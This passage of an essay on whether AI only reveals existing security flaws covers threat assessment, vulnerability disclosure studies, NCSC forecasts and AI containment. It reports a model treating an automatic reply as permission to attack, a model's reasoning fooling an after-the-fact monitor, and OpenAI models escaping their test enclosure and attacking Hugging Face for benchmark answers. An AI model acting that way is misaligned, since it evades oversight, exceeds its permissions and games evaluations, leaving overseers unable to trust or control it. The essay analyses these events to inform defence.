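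AI makes it easier to fake a second opinion that seems independent. A human con artist has to find an accomplice or play two parts convincingly, but an AI agent can open another account and write in a different voice within minutes.

If an AI persuades the bank's administrator to switch off a security check in March, an equally persuasive attacker could have done the same in January, so her gullibility was already a weakness in the January copy. But the missing check is new, and it also lets in attackers who could not have persuaded her.

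Software that makes judgements can also be persuaded to make wrong ones. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A bank that relies on an approval step needs a person who can refuse requests.

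### A claim that no breach could refute

Defenders of the strict claim can answer that a bank was already insecure if it accepted unchecked code, gave an assistant too much power, installed strangers' packages or let one administrator switch off a vital check. On their view, the attacker in each case exploited trust that the bank had misplaced.

This is often a good diagnosis, as it was for the security company's scanner. But critics can reply that if misplaced trust always counts as a flaw, no breach could count against the claim, because the claim's defenders can always find something that the victim should not have trusted. The claim therefore doesn't help the bank know what to expect.

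Any update might contain a mistake, so if accepting such an update is itself a flaw, every system that people maintain is always flawed. The strict claim about secure systems is then true, but almost no systems are secure.

The best reply is that the claim was meant to work more like a theorem than a forecast, and a theorem can be useful even though no observation could refute it. The claim implies that every breach has a cause within the system, so the bank should look for that cause rather than attribute the breach to a brilliant attacker. It also implies that removing unnecessary trust helps against every attacker, including ones more capable than any that exist today. This seems right, but it is advice about how to build systems and doesn't support the conclusion that AI adds little danger.

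The bank can make the claim testable by saying in advance what would count as a flaw. For example, it could state that nobody who can only send messages to version 12 of its login server will get into an account without the password. A single break-in under those conditions would disprove this. Such predictions sometimes fail. For instance, researchers measured timing leaks between programs that the seL4 kernel was supposed to keep apart.

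But a testable statement covers much less. This one leaves out the administrator, and it stops applying when the bank installs version 13 or connects an assistant to the server. To stay protected, the bank would have to write and check a new statement after every change. AI-written proofs may soon make that practical for code, but there is no comparable way to check the staff.

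## What follows for threat assessment

A threat assessment is a judgement about who might attack a system, how likely they are to get in and how much harm they would do. Some people who say that AI only finds existing flaws worry more about attacks, although others often cite the same point as a reason to worry less. On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He said the reason was that organisations had tolerated weaknesses for too long and attackers could now find and exploit them on a far larger scale, not that AI had invented new ways to attack.

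So how worried a person should be depends on what they believe about attackers, defenders and the systems already in use, not on the saying alone.

### Reasons for reassurance

There is some support for the reassuring belief that AI only speeds up familiar attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in its 2026 review that it had seen no real attack in which AI enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: through a program open to the internet, a phishing message, a misused account or a remote-access service. Organisations already know how to defend against all four.

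But a familiar defence can be too slow. Suppose a bank installs fixes three weeks after they come out, and attackers need five weeks to build an exploit from each one. The bank has two weeks to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the bank is exposed to the same kind of attack for 19 days before it installs each fix.

In *The Myths of Mythos*, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis says the strongest attackers gain little from AI. He thinks the major signals-intelligence countries have probably had similar abilities for years, at a higher cost. He sorts attackers into three groups: leading cyber powers such as Russia, China, the US, Britain and Israel; advanced criminals, most of them Russian-speaking; and everyone else. He thinks the first two groups already succeed so often that cheaper tools will add few losses. The third group, which includes countries without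 hacking units and criminals without resources, gains most. He expects a surge in cybercrime that is damaging and expensive but not an existential threat.

This is plausible for targets that states can already get into, though outsiders can't check how often states succeed. Lewis makes an exception for banks, which are better protected than most and could temporarily lose that advantage. He also expects states to use newly found flaws to plant hidden code for later use. If he is right about that, a year with few visible attacks would be weak evidence that the losses are small.

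The assessment also depends on the organisation. A defence ministry that has faced Russian and Chinese hackers for twenty years may notice little change, but a dental clinic that never interested state hackers now has to worry about the attackers who gain most from AI.

Others expect defenders to win in the end. Schneier argues in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that a fixed flaw is gone for good and that AI will eventually find and fix flaws as a normal part of writing software. He still expects the short term to be more dangerous, because many systems can't be patched, many others aren't, and finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that Horne thinks the long-term effect could be positive if technology suppliers use the tools.

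Neither prediction helps much in assessing next year's threats. On 22 June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the US) warned that advanced AI would probably raise cyber risk over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026).

The defenders' eventual advantage also depends on having good enough models. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, points out that newer models will attack software that older models wrote. He adds that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with a Chinese model, because the makers of the leading American models restrict security work. If both sides get comparable tools, the advantage will probably come to depend on things AI can't yet do, such as recruiting an insider, according to a commentary published by RUSI,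 a London defence think tank.

### One way in among many

People who draw the alarming conclusion add different facts to the same saying, namely that flaws are plentiful, many old systems never receive fixes, and an attacker needs only one way in.

Suppose a criminal gang will break into any company it can, and it can reach 5,000 systems, each with a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw the gang could use. If the systems are independent, the chance that none has a usable flaw is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.3%.

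The gang benefits only if it can examine all 5,000 targets. With human experts it might manage 50, which gives a 4.9% chance of finding a way in. AI can raise that chance to 99.3% by examining all of them, without adding any flaws. The company Gambit Security reported a cost of $25 a target for AI attacks on online retailers, and at that rate trying all 5,000 would cost $125,000.

| Systems the gang examines | Chance that each has a usable flaw | Chance that at least one does | Average number that do |
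|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 5 |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.001% | 4.9% | 0.05 |

Making every system ten times safer helps as much as taking nine in ten of them off the internet. To return the gang to its old odds by improving the systems alone, owners would have to make each one a hundred times safer.

For each of the 5,000 companies, the chance of having a usable flaw that the gang also examines was 0.001% before AI and is 0.1% afterwards. That is a hundredfold increase, but any given company is still very unlikely to be broken into. A national agency responsible for all 5,000 should expect a break-in, so a company director's reassurance and an official's alarm may both be justified.

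The calculation assumes that flaws in different systems are independent, but often they aren't, because many systems share code. The PHP flaws showed this. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC issued 110,000 notifications and alerts about them to British organisations. Suppose the 5,000 systems run only 50 different programs, with 100 systems on each, and a flaw in a program opens all 100. The chance of at least one break-in falls to 4.9%, but if one happens, the gang gets into at least 100 systems at once. The average is still five. Shared code makes break-ins rarer but much larger, which is worse for an insurer or a government that can cope with five victims a year but not with hundreds at once.

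The 0.1% is also a guess, and an error in it shifts the estimate for every system at once. Suppose an assessor thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.001%. Putting the average of the two into the formula gives a 92% chance of at least one usable flaw, which is far too high. Running the formula separately for each figure gives 99.3% and 4.9%, and the correct chance is the average of these, about 52%.

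Most attacks also require further steps after getting in. If the gang then has to pass two more barriers, with a 10% chance of passing each, its chance of succeeding anywhere drops from 99.3% to 4.9%. This is the argument for defence in depth, but the probabilities multiply like this only if the barriers fail independently. If two barriers accept the same administrator's password, an attacker who steals it can pass both.

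### Who gained in the first six months

The best evidence on whether attackers or defenders have gained comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The economist Thomas Mosk studied 13 firms that received early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. He compared them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, that Anthropic's terms had barred from its models since September 2025. Mosk counted the vulnerabilities each firm disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch. He then compared the growth in the two groups, using the Chinese firms to estimate what would have happened without access.

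Disclosures at the firms with access more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month over an earlier average of 29. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as flaws that cause crashes. Internal teams at the firms with access found about 4 flaws a month before access and 32 afterwards. A test using a false launch date one year earlier showed no effect, which suggests that the two groups were not already diverging.

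Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison, since they are smaller, disclose under different rules and can use Chinese models. Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China, up to May 2026, when some of the 26 may have been about to gain access. In this comparison the rise was only about 40%, and less certain statistically. But it covers just two months after the launch, before the largest increases, so the true effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

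Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. The share of these firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month started at 1.4% and fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the number exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month, so the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody attacked. The data rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

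Mosk's abstract credits AI with helping defenders fix flaws "before attackers exploited them", but Mosk is more careful in the paper. If defenders were fixing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, the number of zero-days in attacks should fall, and it had not. Mosk thinks any such effect would be delayed, because attackers had prepared most of that summer's zero-days before the launch. Attackers also lacked Mythos Preview for those six months, so the study provides little evidence about what happens once both sides have equal models.

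Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, also responded to the launch. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code then reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. Part of the drop may be due to an earlier trend. If the rest is a real response to the launch, some of the benefit reached software whose makers never had the model.

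### Finding became cheaper than fixing

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the scarce resource is now the work of fixing flaws. "Bugonomics" is their term for the costs and incentives of finding, proving and fixing flaws. The most visible prices used to be for attacks. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, but only for a working, exclusive attack, not a bug report. AI mainly makes defenders' work cheaper, since it can read unfamiliar code, suggest flaws and draft reports.

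Their model adds up the cost of each stage. If *N* reports come in and a share *s* of them are real, then

cost per accepted fix = (generating reports + checking them + preparing fixes + reviewing and releasing fixes) / (*N* × *s*).

Suppose AI writes 1,000 reports about a bank's software for $10 each, and 20% describe real flaws. Checking a report takes two hours and repairing a flaw takes ten, at $100 an hour. The bank spends $10,000 on generating reports, $200,000 on checking them and $200,000 on repairs. Each of the 200 fixes therefore costs $2,050, of which only $50 is for generating reports.

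A better model, with 90% of its reports correct, lowers the cost per fix to about $1,230. But the bank has 900 real flaws to repair, so its total bill rises from $410,000 to $1.11 million, 81% of it for repairs. The repairs take 9,000 hours, more than four people can do in a year. A company can hire that many people, but an open-source project run by two volunteers in the evenings probably can't.

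Attackers don't have to repair the flaws they find, which is one reason to expect them to gain first. But Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers often have cheaper options than exploiting a new flaw. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers got in through vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, abused credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. Someone who can buy a stolen password has little use for an expensive exploit, so cheaper bug finding doesn't raise the number of attacks in proportion.

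Mosk found no bottleneck in fixing. Firms with access took no longer than before to fix flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to them, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions passed on fixes as fast as before. But these findings cover only flaws that had been fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws within a month, while Mosk estimates about 470 extra disclosures a month, so a backlog of undisclosed flaws may have been building. The 13 firms are also among the richest in the world. Pesoli and his co-authors seem closer to the truth for Anthropic's open-source work, where maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

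The ten-hour repair time may not last either. Claude has already repaired some libraries and proved the repairs safe. If AI takes over most of the fixing, installation could become the slowest step, and neither study measures how quickly users install fixes.

### Britain's official assessments

In May 2025 the NCSC published a formal forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. British intelligence analysts use a fixed set of phrases for probability, and the government publishes the range each one stands for. The phrases can mislead readers who don't know the scale. For example, "realistic possibility" sounds like a small chance but means 40% to 50%.

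| What the NCSC forecast up to 2027 | Its wording | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of break-ins more effective, so attacks become more frequent and intense | Almost certainly | 95% or more |
| AI further shortens the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation | Almost certainly | 95% or more |
| More states and other groups gain AI tools for breaking in | Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
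| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences don't improve in time | Realistic possibility | 40% to 50% |
| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Everyone has access to AI for defence | Remote chance | 5% or less |

Events have largely overtaken the NCSC's 2025 forecast about automation. In AISI's 2026 tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on a harder industrial network in 3 of 10. Those networks had no defenders watching them, but the attack on Hugging Face was against a real company. Events rated unlikely should still happen about three times in ten, so this alone doesn't make the forecast a bad one, and the NCSC did warn that "technical surprise is likely". But the forecast is no longer a sound basis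 for planning. The public records of 2026 don't yet clearly show the faster exploitation that the NCSC considered almost certain.

In the same document, the NCSC judged that the growing use of AI in British systems "almost certainly" gives attackers more to attack, which weakens the claim that AI adds nothing new. It listed prompt injection and supply-chain attacks as ways to reach other systems through an AI.

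Later official statements have grown more urgent. In June 2026 Horne said that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC's annual review in November said that "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them," as quoted in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The review recorded 1,831 reports of attacks, 80 of them nationally significant.

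The review also forecast that by 2028 criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. The Reuters report in the Straits Times gives the wording as "highly likely", while techUK's summary gives it as "likely". On the official scale, "highly likely" means 80% to 90% and "likely" means 55% to 75%, so readers who rely on a summary can get a different forecast.

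The NCSC published a new formal assessment alongside the review, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), with projections to 2028. Its overall position has stayed the same. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In December Peter Haigh went further in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that progress in the leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

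### Questions to ask about a particular system

A hospital can't use national forecasts to work out which of its machines to worry about. An assessor needs to know what people mean when they call each machine secure, who can change it, what it trusts, and how soon its owners install fixes. The assessor should also identify the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false, because checking that one is most useful.

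| Question | Patched browser | Old hospital scanner | Proved kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does "secure" mean here? | It has no known flaws | Nothing has gone wrong so far | A proof shows that the code meets its specification |
| Who can change it? | Its maker, the authors of extensions, and the user | The manufacturer's engineers, if it still has any for this model | Anyone who can load a new version or edit the settings |
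| What does it trust? | The update service, the extensions and the operating system | Often anything on the hospital's network | The processor, the memory and, in some versions, the start-up code |
| How fast do fixes arrive? | Within days | Years late, or never | It rarely needs them, but a changed version needs a new proof |
| Which assumption carries the most weight? | Nobody will spend a zero-day on this user | Nobody hostile can reach it | The hardware behaves as the proof assumes |

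The browser certainly has latent flaws, since Mozilla was still fixing more than a hundred per release in November. The high price of a working attack partly protects ordinary users. Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million for one on Chrome, and a buyer who pays that much will use it on a minister or a dissident before using it on a student. AI could remove this protection by making such attacks cheap, or strengthen it by helping developers find and fix the flaws. An assessor can track which is happening by following what brokers pay, though a falling price could also mean that demand has dropped.

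The scanner is in the most danger, and this has little to do with how capable AI is. If it runs an operating system that its maker stopped updating years ago, attackers can look up the flaws, and AI only has to turn them into working attacks. Such a scanner doesn't benefit from Project Glasswing, which may even increase its risk, because a fix for the current version of a program can reveal a flaw that the old version still has. The 0.1% from the earlier calculation would be far too low here, since the chance of a usable flaw may be close to 100% if an attacker can reach the scanner.

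A hospital that can't patch the scanner can still make it harder to reach by putting it on a separate network, where it can connect only to the one computer that stores its images. The strict claim is useful here, because a flaw outside the attacker's reach does no harm. The hospital then has to protect that one computer, which it can patch. Hospitals have good reason to hurry, since Computer Weekly (2026) reports that the NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure (which includes hospitals) and its suppliers between January and May 2026.

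The assessor should spend nearly all the available time on what surrounds the kernel's proved code. How much the proof helps depends on what the kernel is used for. If the kernel keeps a car's music player apart from its brakes, an attacker who takes over the player cannot get from there to the brakes. The proof helps much less if the kernel runs only one program, which holds all of a bank's customer records.

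Asking only whether AI creates new flaws gives the same answer, "no," for all three systems, even though the scanner needs attention this week and the other two probably don't.

### Keeping an AI in

People also use the claim to argue that humans will keep control of very capable AI systems. They reason that developers can confine a dangerous model to a secure computer, and that the model will stay there because nobody can break a secure system.

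This conclusion holds only if the enclosure has no flaw that the model can exploit. People who build an enclosure usually believe it is secure, but they can be wrong. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI left their enclosure through a flaw that its builders did not know about.

This example shows how much comfort the strict claim offers. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its enclosure has a flaw the model could find, and that if so, the model has a 0.01% chance of escaping through it in each test run. Over 50,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is 99.3% if the flaw exists and zero if it doesn't, or 9.9% overall. A million more runs would raise the overall chance only to 10%. After tens of thousands of runs, the risk of escape therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the enclosure is to have such a flaw.

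That 10% is specific to one model. A more capable successor may find a flaw that the current model would never notice, so a year of uneventful tests is weak evidence about next year's model. The laboratory can lower the figure by keeping the enclosure small, limiting its outside connections, and proving what it can about them. It can't reduce the figure to zero while people read what the model writes, because the model might persuade one of them to help it.

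Most AI systems aren't isolated, because companies connect them to email, code and the internet to make them useful. A model that already has access doesn't need to break in. Schneier compares such models to genies, which grant a wish in a way nobody wanted, and argues that people can never specify a goal completely in ordinary language. He thinks OpenAI's models, which had a benchmark to pass, attacked Hugging Face to get the answers.

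Schneier goes too far when he concludes that restricted releases, kill switches and pauses in research are all futile because anyone can download a model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and run it without safeguards. He is right that restricting American companies won't stop a determined attacker for long, and Hugging Face's trouble in getting help shows that restrictions have drawbacks. But the firms in Mosk's study used a head start of a few months to find and fix thousands of flaws, and a delay of the same length could give laboratories time to use a new model to test their enclosures before relying on them to contain it.
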